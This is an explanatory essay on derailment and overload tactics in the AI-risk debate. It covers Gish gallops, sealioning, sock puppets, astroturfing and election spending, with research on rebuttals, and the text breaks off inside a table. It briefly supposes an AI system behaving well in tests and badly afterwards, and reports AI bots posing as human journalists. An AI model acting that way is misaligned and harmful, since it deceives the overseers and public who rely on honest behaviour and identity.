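# Derailment and Overload Tactics in the Public Debate about AI Risk, and How to Answer Them

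## The tactics, the participants and why replying costs more than attacking

Derailment and overload tactics are ways of arguing that keep a discussion away from its subject. Derailment changes the subject, while overload gives one side more claims or questions than it can answer. Creationists and tobacco companies relied on such methods decades before AI became a political issue. The same methods now appear in the public debate about AI risk, which concerns whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and what companies and governments should do in advance. People on every side accuse their opponents of using them.

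This invented exchange contains most of these tactics. A software tester, commenting on a news story about an AI bill, supports its requirement that companies let outside experts test their most powerful models before release. The first reply makes eleven objections in one paragraph, including that language models only predict words, that nobody can define "powerful", that China will not test anything and that the bill's sponsor takes money from billionaires. Another reader courteously asks for her evidence, and she links to a report. He asks how she knows its authors are reliable, then what she means by "reliable", and returns the next morning with a new question. Someone else asks why she has never mentioned the children whom chatbots have harmed. Another person posts a picture of a burning data centre with the caption "your move". An opponent of the bill, posing as a worried mother, agrees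 with the tester and adds that AI engineers deserve whatever is coming to them. Then a commenter says it would be wiser to wait because nobody knows what the bill would do to hospitals or small firms, and within the hour a dozen new accounts repeat this in nearly the same words. Hardly any of the thread's ninety comments discuss outside testing.

### The tactics

The eleven objections make up a Gish gallop, a rapid series of weak claims, too many to answer in the time available. Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist who defended the teaching of evolution in American schools, named the tactic in 1994 after Duane Gish, a creationist who used it in debates with biologists. A gallop can contain a good point, but the audience can't easily pick it out.

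The courteous questioner is sealioning, which means making persistent, polite demands for evidence or debate in bad faith, here to wear her down. The word comes from a 2014 webcomic by David Malki, in which a sea lion overhears a woman's remark about sea lions and follows her home asking her to justify it. Bad faith means taking part in a discussion for a purpose other than the one professed. Only bad faith distinguishes sealioning from curiosity, and the first few questions may look exactly alike.

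Asking about chatbots and children is whataboutism if it raises a different wrong instead of addressing her claim. The other wrong is often real. Chatbots may well have harmed children, but people in the thread would still have to settle whether outsiders should test models.

The burning data centre is provocation, or trolling, which means posting something to draw an angry or extreme reaction that discredits whoever gives it. The worried mother is a sock puppet, an account whose operator hides behind an invented person. A sock puppet needs no reaction from the tester, because its operator writes the extreme statement while posing as someone on her side. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist, and Tyler Johnston, the head of a watchdog group, alleged a real case in 2026. According to the newsletter Obsolete, they linked the X account "John Doomer", which posted violent rhetoric in the voice of someone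 terrified of AI, to a pro-industry nonprofit.

The warning about hospitals is an example of fear, uncertainty and doubt (FUD, a phrase from the 1970s computer industry), a strategy of making people too worried or unsure to choose what a rival proposes. The warning can work without proof that the bill would hurt hospitals, as long as a legislator cannot rule it out. If someone paid or organised the dozen accounts that repeated the warning, that was astroturfing, which means making arranged activity look like spontaneous public opinion. The line in the gallop about the sponsor's billionaires is an attack on motive, which means criticising why a person holds a view without addressing the view itself.

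### Why the reply costs more

Making a claim or asking a question takes less effort than answering it. In 2013 Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, said that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Brandolini's law, as this is known, is a quip and the factor of ten was not measured, but a rough calculation suggests it may even be too low. Suppose each of the eleven objections took ten seconds to type and takes fifteen minutes to check and answer with a source. Typing them all took a little under two minutes, while answering them takes the tester two and three-quarter hours, ninety times as long.

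Replying takes her more work because she has to find out where a claim came from, check whether it is true and explain the result to readers who know neither, while her opponent needs only a sentence that sounds plausible. He can drop any objection she refutes without losing anything, but one slip in her eleven answers gives him something to quote. Asking questions is even easier, since someone who only asks makes no claim that could turn out to be wrong.

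The onlookers are usually the people both sides want to reach. If the tester answers three objections out of eleven, a reader cannot tell whether she lacked the time or an answer for the other eight, and may take her silence as defeat. If she answers all eleven, the thread becomes about her opponent's list, and few people will read to the end.

Brandolini's law applies better to talk than to paid campaigns, which can be expensive. Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread warnings about Chinese AI, after she received one of the offers herself. Such an attacker has a larger budget, but a single critic may be able to expose the scheme for much less than it cost.

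The tactics also use up different resources. A Gish gallop takes time, mostly in one sitting. Sealioning takes time and attention over a longer period, because a person who spends three days answering questions is not writing anything else. Whataboutism shifts the audience's attention to a new subject, and it may not come back. Provocation makes people lose their temper, which can damage their reputation because a screenshot of the angry reply can outlive the post that caused it. Sock puppets damage reputation directly, and FUD reduces support for a proposal among undecided people. Legal demands, such as the subpoenas that OpenAI has sent to nonprofits critical of it, cost money. Protecting one of these resources can mean losing another. The tester gets her evening back by ignoring the sealioner, but if she ignores the sock puppet, people may believe its threats came from her own side.

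### The participants

Safety advocates warn that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and call for precautions. They include small advocacy groups such as Encode, researchers who have left AI companies in protest, and some people who still run AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave $1 million to Public First, a network of political committees that favours tighter regulation, according to Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. Opponents regard the whole movement as a product of such money. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, blamed the public's dislike of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Roytburg (2025), *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage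 at top newsrooms* describes a narrower complaint, about fellowships that place early-career reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg and NBC News. The fellows have complete editorial independence, but allies of the industry believe the arrangement tilts the coverage.

Industry groups are the companies, investors and political organisations that oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic's donations show that the term does not cover every AI company. OpenAI is hard to classify because its leaders have put money into fighting regulation, but by September 2026 the company was backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits of AI developers, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Some of its employees had also given more than $200,000 to a committee working against the one that OpenAI's president funded.

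Present-harm critics think attention should go to what AI already does to people. The AI Now Institute, for instance, studies how large technology firms steer AI research through their money and their presence at conferences. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, works on chatbots that harm children, social media in schools and the spread of data centres. When people like these ask "what about the children?", they are generally sincere. They also don't always oppose safety advocates. The Tech Oversight Project's June 2026 newsletter, *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, attacked a draft federal law partly because it would override state AI safety laws, and cited a poll in which voters wanted to keep the state laws on catastrophic risk.

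Sceptics about AI risk think a catastrophe is unlikely or too vaguely described to plan for, and many have no stake in the industry. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. While 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks, 12% wanted less, and the remaining 40% or so were content with the existing level. The survey is ten years old and predates every system now in dispute, but it shows that experts could doubt the urgency before anybody was paying for doubt on a large scale.

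### Leading the Future, Build American AI and OpenAI

Leading the Future, the best-funded of the industry's political organisations, is a network built around super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. It backs friendly candidates in both parties through donations and digital advertising (Fortune, 2025), and it campaigns against candidates who want stricter rules. Two political consultants, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, run the network, and Nathan Leamer runs its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI. Transformer's *The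 GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces both Moffatt and Leamer to the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. The agencies approached influencers on behalf of Build American AI, and Lorenz and Johnston tied "John Doomer" to it. Obsolete calls the nonprofit a dark money group, meaning one that does not disclose its donors.

The founders took their model from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network for which Vlasto was spokesman and which spent about $135 million in 2024. Transformer reported that many of Fairshake's advertisements never mentioned cryptocurrency. One called a candidate a liar and a bully and falsely suggested that she or he had taken money from drug and oil companies. Advertisements like this derail debate on the scale of an election, because voters hear about a politician's character but not the policy at stake.

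Both sides, however, spend money on elections. Leading the Future and Public First together put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries, by Sledge's count. Of that, $21.3 million went into a single race, in which Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety law, lost. In late June, Fortune (2026) put the split at $22 million from groups on the industry's side and nearly $28 million from those on the safety side. The spending did not reliably win elections. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in the November general election lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

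OpenAI denies any affiliation with Leading the Future. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 1 June 2026) says that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman and his wife Anna act in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI does not direct the group or have any view into its operations. It also asks advocacy groups not to use "tactics like astroturfing". A spokesperson told *WIRED* that the company had not given funding or other support to Build American AI either. The Brockmans had promised $50 million and paid $25 million of it by the time Brockman told colleagues in June that he had no plans to give more. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes this decision to pressure from staff.

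Critics doubt that OpenAI and Leading the Future are separate. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part in early conversations about the need for such an effort and, by *WIRED*'s account, helped to set the group up, though he says he has had no part in its daily running or decisions. Obsolete, whose author opposes OpenAI's politics, reports that Leamer referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, which the company disputed. It also quotes a Washington policy strategist who says that congressional offices routinely mistake the group's wishes for OpenAI's. The denial could still be literally true. A company can decline to fund or direct a group that its executives helped to found, and still benefit when legislators don't distinguish between the two. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) does not establish whether OpenAI itself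 paid Leading the Future, because its total of more than $180 million for political groups close to the industry combines companies with individual executives, and OpenAI with Anthropic.

### A watchdog that is also a party

Much of the investigative evidence about these campaigns comes from Model Republic, a publication of The Midas Project, the nonprofit Johnston founded. The Midas Project says it monitors AI companies and counters "corporate propaganda", and it refuses money from those companies and their leaders. That rule removes one conflict of interest, but the group is still a campaigner with opponents. OpenAI has suggested that competitors may be funding its nonprofit critics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI sent subpoenas to some of these critics, including The Midas Project.

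Model Republic's reporting tends to be more careful than its headlines. Its article *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* examined posts by about a dozen conservative influencers who turned on a chip-export bill within a day or so of each other in January 2026. Several used the same phrases, and two made the same rare typing error, a lower-case L in place of the capital I in "AI", which is good evidence that they copied from a common text. Some had apparent ties to earlier campaigns by a firm that pays influencers. The article concedes that the firm's involvement is unconfirmed, and that the talking points may simply have spread among like-minded people. The shared wording is only weak evidence that anyone was paid to post.

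In another case, the accused super PAC confirmed part of the accusation. Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, described an email to Encode from a bot posing as a reporter for a news site that attacked critics of the AI industry. The headline said that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, judged the links to OpenAI circumstantial. The super PAC, Leading the Future, replied that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor. The site's link to the super PAC's vendor is therefore established, but the phrase "OpenAI's super PAC" presupposes that the super PAC is OpenAI's, which OpenAI disputes.

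### An early warning about the discussion itself

Five years before Leading the Future began, Critch and Krueger listed damaged discussion among the hazards of AI. Their research agenda distinguishes deployments of dangerous systems from the social conditions that make them more likely. These conditions include reckless races between developers and "discourse impairment", in which people and institutions have trouble communicating about the risk of extinction and so fail to assess and address it together.

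They gave four ways this could happen. Too many false alarms could teach the public to ignore the subject. Arguments about AI could become partisan, as arguments about climate change had. Researchers might stop sharing what they know for fear that spreading it is dangerous. And the likeness to science fiction could make the subject seem unserious. None of the four is a deliberate tactic or requires bad faith, and false alarms and secrecy would come largely from people who take the danger seriously. But deliberate tactics can make these problems worse. A sock puppet that predicts the apocalypse adds to the false alarms, and election spending on both sides makes the subject more partisan. As a safeguard, Critch and Krueger proposed monitoring whether AI researchers feel able to state their views honestly in public, and whether public and expert opinion on the risks agree. They offered no technical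 research for this and suggested that social scientists take it up.

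## Deciding whether it is a tactic and whether to reply

Critch and Krueger feared that people would fail to discuss the risk of extinction together, and treating honest doubters as saboteurs adds to that failure. The software tester in the comment thread has to decide whether the man who keeps asking for her evidence is trying to wear her down and, separately, whether answering him would be worth her time. She can ignore an honest question if nobody else is reading the thread, but a dishonest one may deserve a careful reply if a legislator's staff are following along.

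### Signs and cheap tests

Someone answering a critic cannot see his purpose, but she can judge it by how he responds to her answers. He is more likely to be using a tactic if he repeats a question without saying what was wrong with her answer, refuses to say which of his objections matters most, or keeps changing what evidence he demands. For example, when she links to a report, he may ask for a peer-reviewed paper, and when she finds one, he may ask who paid for it.

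All of these have innocent explanations. Her answer may have been unclear, or forty other comments may have buried it. Demands also change when an answer exposes a new problem. And a person with several real doubts may resent having to choose among them.

Two tests take her only a sentence each. She can offer to settle one claim: he picks his strongest objection, she answers it properly, and they agree to leave the rest. Or she can ask what evidence would change his mind. *Just Asking! On "Friendly" Forms of Harassment* (Claeys, 2024) takes from earlier researchers a definition of good faith that supports the second test, roughly a willingness to change one's view in response to some conceivable evidence or argument. Plenty of sincere people have never thought about what would change their minds, so it proves little if he has no answer. She should also be ready to answer the question herself.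 If no result could persuade her that a model is safe to release without outside testing, he has as much reason to give up on the discussion as she does.

Failing both tests suggests that a sixth answer will settle no more than the fifth did. That is reason enough for her to stop replying, even though it doesn't show that he is lying.

Claeys, a philosopher at the University of Antwerp, goes further and argues that sealioning does not require malice. She describes a double bind in which the target either spends her energy answering the questions or looks as if she has no argument. In her example, the host of a Belgian talk show in 2020 asked the Belgian-Iranian actress Sachli Gholamalizad several times whether the racism she described was real. He had invited her to hear about her life, and he thanked her for her insights. Claeys still counts the interview as harassment because of its effect.

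Judging by effect avoids having to guess someone's intent, but it is hard to apply to the AI debate. Claeys's case depends on the host demanding proof of something researchers had already documented thoroughly. Experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a sceptic who asks for the evidence again is often asking about something he couldn't have looked up.

### How much the signs prove

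An example with invented numbers shows how much one sign should raise suspicion. Suppose 1,000 people put persistent questions to safety advocates, 100 of them in bad faith, and each sign appears in 40% of the bad-faith questioners and 10% of the sincere ones. One sign is repeating a question after it has been answered, which 40 bad-faith questioners and 90 sincere ones will do. The chance that someone who does this is acting in bad faith is therefore 40 in 130, or about 31%, up from 10% for the whole group.

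If changing demands are an independent sign, 16 of those 40 and 9 of those 90 will also show it, which raises the figure to 64%. A third independent sign raises it to 88%. The calculation is quicker in odds. They start at 1 to 9, and each sign multiplies them by four, giving 4 to 9, then 16 to 9, then 64 to 9.

How common bad faith is in a given place matters as much as the signs of it in a particular comment. It may be rare on a specialist forum but common under a viral post about an election.

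| Chance of bad faith before any sign | One sign | Two independent signs | Three independent signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 8% | 25% | 57% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 64% | 88% |
| 1 in 3 | 67% | 89% | 97% |

The signs usually aren't independent, and when they aren't, these figures are too high. Carelessness alone can produce all three signs. A sincere man who skimmed the tester's answer will repeat his question, ask for something else when he finally reads her reply, and refuse to choose a point because he has not followed any of them. Suppose that among people who repeat a question, 40% of the sincere ones also change their demands, against 60% of those in bad faith. Then 36 sincere people and 24 in bad faith show both signs, and the chance of bad faith is 40% instead of 64%. If the three signs always came together, the second and third would add nothing, and the chance would stay at 31%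 instead of the 88% we get by assuming independence.

Evidence in his favour also counts, though people who are already annoyed tend to forget it. If he concedes a point, and sincere people are four times as likely to do so, his concession cancels one sign that he is using a tactic.

Even at 64%, more than a third of the people she accused would be innocent, and a false accusation is worse than failing to call out a real sea lion. It insults someone she might have persuaded and derails her own thread by changing the subject from the bill to his character. Onlookers who had the same question will conclude that she could not answer it. Singal, in *Of Course The Sea Lion Is Right*, complains that people constantly use the sea lion label to fend off criticism of their opinions, and that the charge is hard to prove because nobody can see another person's motives. If accusing an honest person does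 nine times as much damage as failing to call out a sea lion, she should accuse only when the chance of bad faith is above 90%. Three independent signs are not enough to raise it that far from 1 in 10.

A person can decline to continue without proving the other side's intent, because a reply such as "I answered this on Tuesday, here is the link, and I'm leaving it there" accuses nobody. Unlike intent, identity is something people can check, as Johnston did with the bot that posed as a reporter.

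### LessWrong and the word "sealioning"

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where many safety advocates write, has argued about this for years. One of its most persistent commenters, Said Achmiz, habitually asked authors to define a term or give an example. In a long thread around New Year 2020, another member, Duncan Sabien, pointed out that people outside the forum already had a name for such questioning.

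A moderator accepted that people need words for patterns of behaviour and that Sabien had offered this one in good faith, but objected that it portrays the person asking for clarification as an oppressor and the attempt to reason as the offence. The comic did not fit either, because a comment under a public post on a discussion site does not intrude on anyone's home. One member said that where he came from, the word was mainly a sign of anti-intellectualism. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site and had complained about Achmiz's questions in that thread, agreed that it was better to study the term at a distance than to apply it to a person.

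Sabien argued that a short name, such as "witch-hunt", lets people raise a suspicion without writing pages to explain it. This is useful, but only if listeners agree on what the name means, and they disagree even about the comic. In March 2026 a reader commenting on Language Log's *TIL* (2026) thought the sea lion had been judged unfairly, since the humans had made their remark in public. The tester can avoid this argument by describing what the man did ("you've asked this three times").

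Achmiz's case went on for another five years. In 2023 the moderators temporarily banned both Achmiz and Sabien, one of his accusers, until each agreed to terms with them. Arnold (2023) noted in *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads* that both were among the users who attracted the most complaints. Habryka (2025) then announced in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that Achmiz was banned for three years. He estimated that he had spent around a hundred hours on the problem almost every year.

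Habryka based the ban on a pattern of conduct. Achmiz would post a short question that made the author look negligent, the author would write a long answer, and Achmiz would dismiss it. When asked what standard he was applying, Achmiz would say he was only discussing the subject. Habryka guessed that a satisfactory answer takes about five times as long to write as the critical comment. He did not think authors could ignore the questions, because few readers knew the history and each new reader took silence as a sign that the author had no answer.

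In *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), a friend of Achmiz mainly objected that Habryka never asked whether the questions were good. In one of Habryka's examples, Achmiz doubted that a post about yeast had taught readers enough to make cider, and he cited instructions warning that naive methods give poor results. He may well have been right. Good questions are also quicker to ask than to answer, so the effort ratio cannot separate them from bad ones.

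The friend also checked two of the authors who, according to Habryka, had been discouraged by Achmiz. Scott Alexander didn't remember any personal experience with Achmiz, though he trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation they might have had in 2019. Jacob Falkovich had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz had changed from negative to positive. But other complaints held up. Sabien had withheld a post because of Achmiz, and another prominent author thought it would be good if Achmiz left. The friend argued that a milder remedy already existed, since authors could bar Achmiz from their own posts and eight had done so.

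The reply is persuasive about the merits of the questions and about the two authors, but less persuasive about the effort of answering them. Its argument depends on the community rewarding good answers and voting down poor questions, but Habryka suspected that only a handful of people were still voting three or four replies into these threads. Fair questions can also exhaust someone if there are enough of them. Well-informed people still dispute Habryka's verdict even though he had years of records to go on, and the tester has only one thread.

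### When length is honest

Sceptics can turn the charge of overload against safety advocates. Someone who asks why an AI system would harm anybody may get a link to a book, or to the Sequences, the hundreds of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky that shaped LessWrong. Posting the link takes ten seconds, but the reading takes weeks, and if advocates won't consider the person's objections until it is finished, the reading list has the same effect as a Gish gallop.

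LessWrong's history gives this complaint some support. When Habryka planned the site's relaunch in 2017, he quoted a member, Anna Salamon, who wanted a single set of posts that participants "are supposed to read", so that people with the same background could build on earlier arguments without starting again. This suits members but shuts out everyone else. The site's disputes about moderation can also take a long time to read. Habryka counted about 64,000 words in one thread, which would take more than four hours.

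Safety advocates can fairly reply that unfamiliar arguments need length. The claim "vaccines cause autism" can be short because everyone already knows what vaccines and autism are. Someone arguing that an AI system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards has to explain how developers train such systems, what a test can detect and why the two situations differ. Without those steps, the argument is easier to read, but its conclusion sounds like science fiction and is easier to dismiss.

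Length alone doesn't show that an argument is a tactic. The steps of a long argument depend on each other, unlike the claims in a Gish gallop, so refuting one weakens the conclusion. An honest author can say which steps the conclusion depends on, state the conclusion and its main reason in a paragraph, and refer a critic to the relevant chapter rather than the whole book. "Read the Sequences", as an answer to a specific objection, does none of these things, however good the essays are.

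### Whether a reply helps the onlookers

The most direct evidence about how a reply affects onlookers comes from six online experiments that Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch of the University of Erfurt published in 2019. The experiments had 1,773 participants in total, and five were about vaccination and one about climate change. In the first, 112 German students listened to a radio-style debate, while in the largest, 921 people in the United States read a debate.

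Schmid and Betsch gave every participant an interview with someone who denied the science. In the vaccination debates, he might insist that nobody should have an injection unless it was 100% safe. They randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. In the first, nobody answered the denier. In the second, an advocate for science gave a topic rebuttal, which answers a false claim with the facts on its subject, here the vaccine's safety record and the laboratories that check each batch. In the third, the advocate gave a technique rebuttal, which explains the misleading method a claim uses. He pointed out that demanding perfect safety is an impossible expectation, since not even aspirin is perfectly safe. In the fourth, the advocate gave both rebuttals. Participants reported their attitude to vaccination or climate action, and their intention to act, before and after the debate.

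When no advocate answered, attitudes fell by 0.49 standard deviations more, and intentions by 0.57 more, than when one did. Technique rebuttal reduced the fall in both by 0.31. Topic rebuttal reduced it by 0.21 for attitudes and 0.33 for intentions. A shift of 0.3 would move a person from the middle of a group of a hundred to about 62nd place. Combining the rebuttals brought no clear gain over using one, so an advocate can use whichever she knows better.

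The rebuttals also helped most with American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines, whom advocates tend to assume they cannot persuade. These groups were swayed more when nobody answered, although Schmid and Betsch treated the comparisons as exploratory.

But a reply only limited the harm. In five of the six experiments, the debate usually left the audience worse off even with an advocate present. Schmid and Betsch concluded that an advocate should refuse to take part if refusing would get the debate cancelled. They measured opinions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the benefit of replying lasted.

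The experiments concerned questions on which scientists overwhelmingly agree, so safety advocates can take only limited lessons from them. The tester can use topic rebuttal on what the bill requires, because she can quote the text, but she has no comparable consensus to cite if she says that catastrophe is likely. Technique rebuttal may transfer better, since demanding perfect proof is as unreasonable about AI models as it is about vaccines, but sceptics can also use technique rebuttal against her.

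### The fear that corrections backfire

Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (2020) advises readers not to hold back a correction for fear that it will strengthen the false claim, an effect it describes as occasional. Many people hesitate because they have heard of this effect. Early studies gave some reason to worry, since repetition makes a claim familiar and people tend to believe familiar claims, but later work has mostly removed the worry.

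The hardest case is a correction that reaches people who had never heard the claim. Psychologists tested this in three experiments, in which 1,156 participants read invented news reports. In one report, a football team had dropped its star player, and some readers learned only that a failed drug test was not the reason. Both immediately and a week later, those readers were no more likely to blame drugs than readers who had heard nothing about a test. When the experimenters chose stories that made readers suspicious of the correction, it did backfire in readers' written answers, but not on rating scales. Earlier experiments with 1,718 participants also found substantial evidence against backfire. The tester therefore mainly risks a backfire among readers who already distrust her.

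Researchers also disagree about how much corrections achieve. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined the results of dozens of studies and reported that attempts to debunk false claims about science did not succeed on average. According to Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, that result came from averaging how far a correction lowered belief in the false claim with how much of the false belief survived, which counted as a negative number. Suppose a false claim raises belief by ten points and a correction removes five of them. The method records plus five for the correction and minus five for what remains, so the average is zero even though the correction removed half of the false claim's effect.

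Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the method, partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities. They said they had never claimed that corrections have no effect, and they put the effect of correction alone at 0.39 standard deviations. An earlier analysis of corrections on all subjects had found an effect about three times as large. They also saw signs that researchers leave ineffective corrections unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller than 0.39. The two teams therefore disagree about a definition, but both accept that corrections reduce false beliefs without eliminating them. The same seems to be true of conspiracy theories. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*, reports that fact-checking and alternative explanations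 modestly reduced belief in them.

### How many new readers a reply brings

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers decided who saw the false claim. Online, a reply can expose more people to the claim by pushing the thread up their feeds, and anyone with a large following who quotes a post to refute it shows it to their followers.

A reply to a misleading post can increase the total harm by bringing the post new readers, even if it doesn't backfire and each person who reads it is misled less than they would have been by the post alone. As a rough example, suppose 1,000 people have read the post, and a reply halves its effect on everyone who sees both. If the reply brings no new readers, it halves the harm. If it brings 1,000 more, the harm returns to its original level, and if it brings 3,000 more, the harm doubles. Such a reply is worth posting only if it less than doubles the audience.

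Phillips (2018), in *The Oxygen of Amplification*, examined the same problem in journalism. She interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news media, mostly about coverage of trolls, conspiracy theorists and white nationalists around the 2016 American election. Even critical stories had made those groups more visible and rewarded their methods. But the reporters also worried about staying silent. A less informed colleague might cover the story badly, the public would lose a chance to learn how the manipulation worked, and ignoring the problem would not make it go away.

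Phillips suggests asking whether a story has reached a tipping point, where it has spread beyond the community in which it began, and then weighing the benefits of coverage against the harm. For a falsehood, she also suggests asking whether readers would learn something useful from the debunking, such as how the manipulators argue, and whether they could do anything about it. She meant the advice for ordinary social media users too, since they also spread stories.

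Her evidence is testimony from experienced people, which cannot show how much critics contributed to any story's spread. She was also writing about violent bigots. A safety advocate who decides that an economist's doubts about an AI bill should get no attention is using a rule meant for dealing with harassment to avoid an argument.

On this test, the tester should leave an anonymous post with forty views alone, even if it is outrageous. She should answer the same claim if a legislator repeats it at a hearing, because people are already listening and some of them will vote. In cases between these two, she can often correct the claim without sending anyone to it by writing her own post about what the bill requires, without linking to or quoting the original. Where she can predict the claim, she can also warn people before they meet it, which is called inoculation.

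### The silence about TESCREAL

Effective altruists, who try to work out how money and careers can do the most good, have argued about whether they got this decision wrong. Their movement has provided much of the funding for AI safety research. The philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the group's ideas to eugenics and blame these movements for the race to build ever more powerful AI.

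In late 2023, after the first international AI Safety Summit, a member of the effective altruists' forum argued that the movement's policy of ignoring Torres had failed. The member said that Torres had published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that academics were citing the criticism sympathetically, and that possible allies now thought the movement was evil. The member feared that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, would suffer next. Another member doubted that any response would have prevented this and defended ignoring critics as a sound rule when conflict attracts clicks. A third wanted calm, boring, factual replies, because silence can look like contempt. These replies would not convert Torres, but people who looked up the accusations would find another side.

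Another objection was that rebuttals could not address some of the quarrel's causes. Critics focused on present harms believed that people worried about catastrophe had ignored their concerns, and hardly any prominent effective altruists had publicly supported Gebru when she lost her job, though doing so would have been easy. The member who wanted more pushback accepted much of this but still thought Torres need not have become so influential. Some people in the discussion attributed the criticism to Torres's personal disappointments, which attacked Torres's motives without answering the claims about eugenics.

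In *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community*, Christopher King argued that the critics were judging the movement socially and were not, for the time being, interested in arguments about whether AI could end humanity. He tried conciliation, writing to Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender to praise a paper by one and an editorial by the other, and to express regret that people in his community had treated them harshly. He reports no reply from either. He also invited his readers to send similar messages, which was riskier than he seems to have realised, because many similar friendly letters can look like an organised campaign.

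The claim that silence let the criticism spread remains a guess, since nobody can test what more rebuttals would have done. The experiments on science denial lend it some support, because audiences did worst when nobody answered, but those experiments dealt with vaccines rather than the origins of a social movement. It is easier to say when replying became worthwhile. While TESCREAL was mostly a word on Twitter, replying to every use of it would have drawn more attention to it. Once the *Bulletin* had published Torres, a short factual letter to the magazine would have reached readers who had already seen the accusations, with little risk of spreading them further.

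## Answering a flood of arguments

Someone writing a letter to the *Bulletin* could spend a week addressing one set of accusations. A person replying to a Gish gallop doesn't have that much time, so they have to choose which claims to leave unanswered.

### Why the reply never catches up

Suppose a local radio station invites the software tester to discuss the AI bill and gives each guest three minutes. Her opponent uses his three minutes to make twelve objections, at fifteen seconds each. If she needs ninety seconds to rebut each one, answering all twelve would take eighteen minutes. In three minutes she can rebut two, leaving ten unanswered. Even at forty-five seconds per rebuttal, she could answer only four.

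Scott (1994) named the tactic in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, where she gives an example of why rebuttals take so long. In a debate with a biologist, a creationist remarks that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous palaeontologist, said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The biologist then has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and that a famous scientist's opinion would not settle the question anyway. However many such claims the biologist answers, the audience goes home thinking "Yeah, but" about one he skipped.

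A comment thread has no time limit, so the tester can look things up before she replies. But answers attract new objections. If she answers all twelve and each answer draws two more, she has twenty-four to deal with by the evening. Radio listeners forget most of what they hear, but any objection she misses in a thread stays there for everyone who arrives later. It helps to answer the main objection in a separate comment, so that people can find the answer and the replies beneath it stay on one subject.

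The claims in a long document don't change, but there may be hundreds of them, and few readers will check any. Most see the footnotes and assume that somebody has checked the claims. Even a critic with a week to spare can't check two hundred claims, but she can trace the document's conclusion back to the few claims that support it, or check a random sample. If she draws ten at random and finds four wrong, the share of wrong claims in the whole document is probably between 12% and 74%. That range is wide, but it is enough to warn readers against relying on the document unchecked. She should also tell readers how she chose the claims, because if she had looked for the four worst errors instead, she would know nothing about the other 196.

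### Spreading in competitive debate

Competitive debaters in the United States have developed a style called "spreading", a blend of "speed" and "reading", in which they talk extremely fast to make more arguments than the other team can answer. It became popular in policy debate, where teams argue over a proposed government policy, and in the 1990s it dominated the American school circuit. Judges commonly treat an unanswered argument as conceded, which gives them a simple reason for awarding a win. So even a poor argument is worth making, because the other team must spend time on it or lose the point.

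Spreading is fairer than a Gish gallop because both teams know that an unanswered argument counts as conceded, both have equal time and can use the tactic, and the judge takes notes. Radio listeners don't take notes or follow that rule, but some will still assume that silence means concession. The tester should say that she is skipping objections for lack of time, not because she accepts them. She can also group arguments, as debaters do, by finding an assumption that several of them share and answering it once.

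### Choosing the claim to answer

The political journalist Mehdi Hasan devotes a chapter of his book on winning arguments to this problem. According to Boing Boing's *How to beat Trump's infamous debating tactic gish galloping* (2023), he recommends singling out weak claims to debunk, telling the audience what the opponent is doing, and refusing to let him move on. The last two are good advice for the AI debate too. Singling out a weak claim is riskier there, as a list of twelve common objections to AI risk shows. The right-hand column gives what would follow for the tester's proposal of outside testing before release if her opponent were right.

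| Objection | What follows for outside testing if it is true |
|---|---|
| Language models only predict the next word | Little, because the words can include working computer code |
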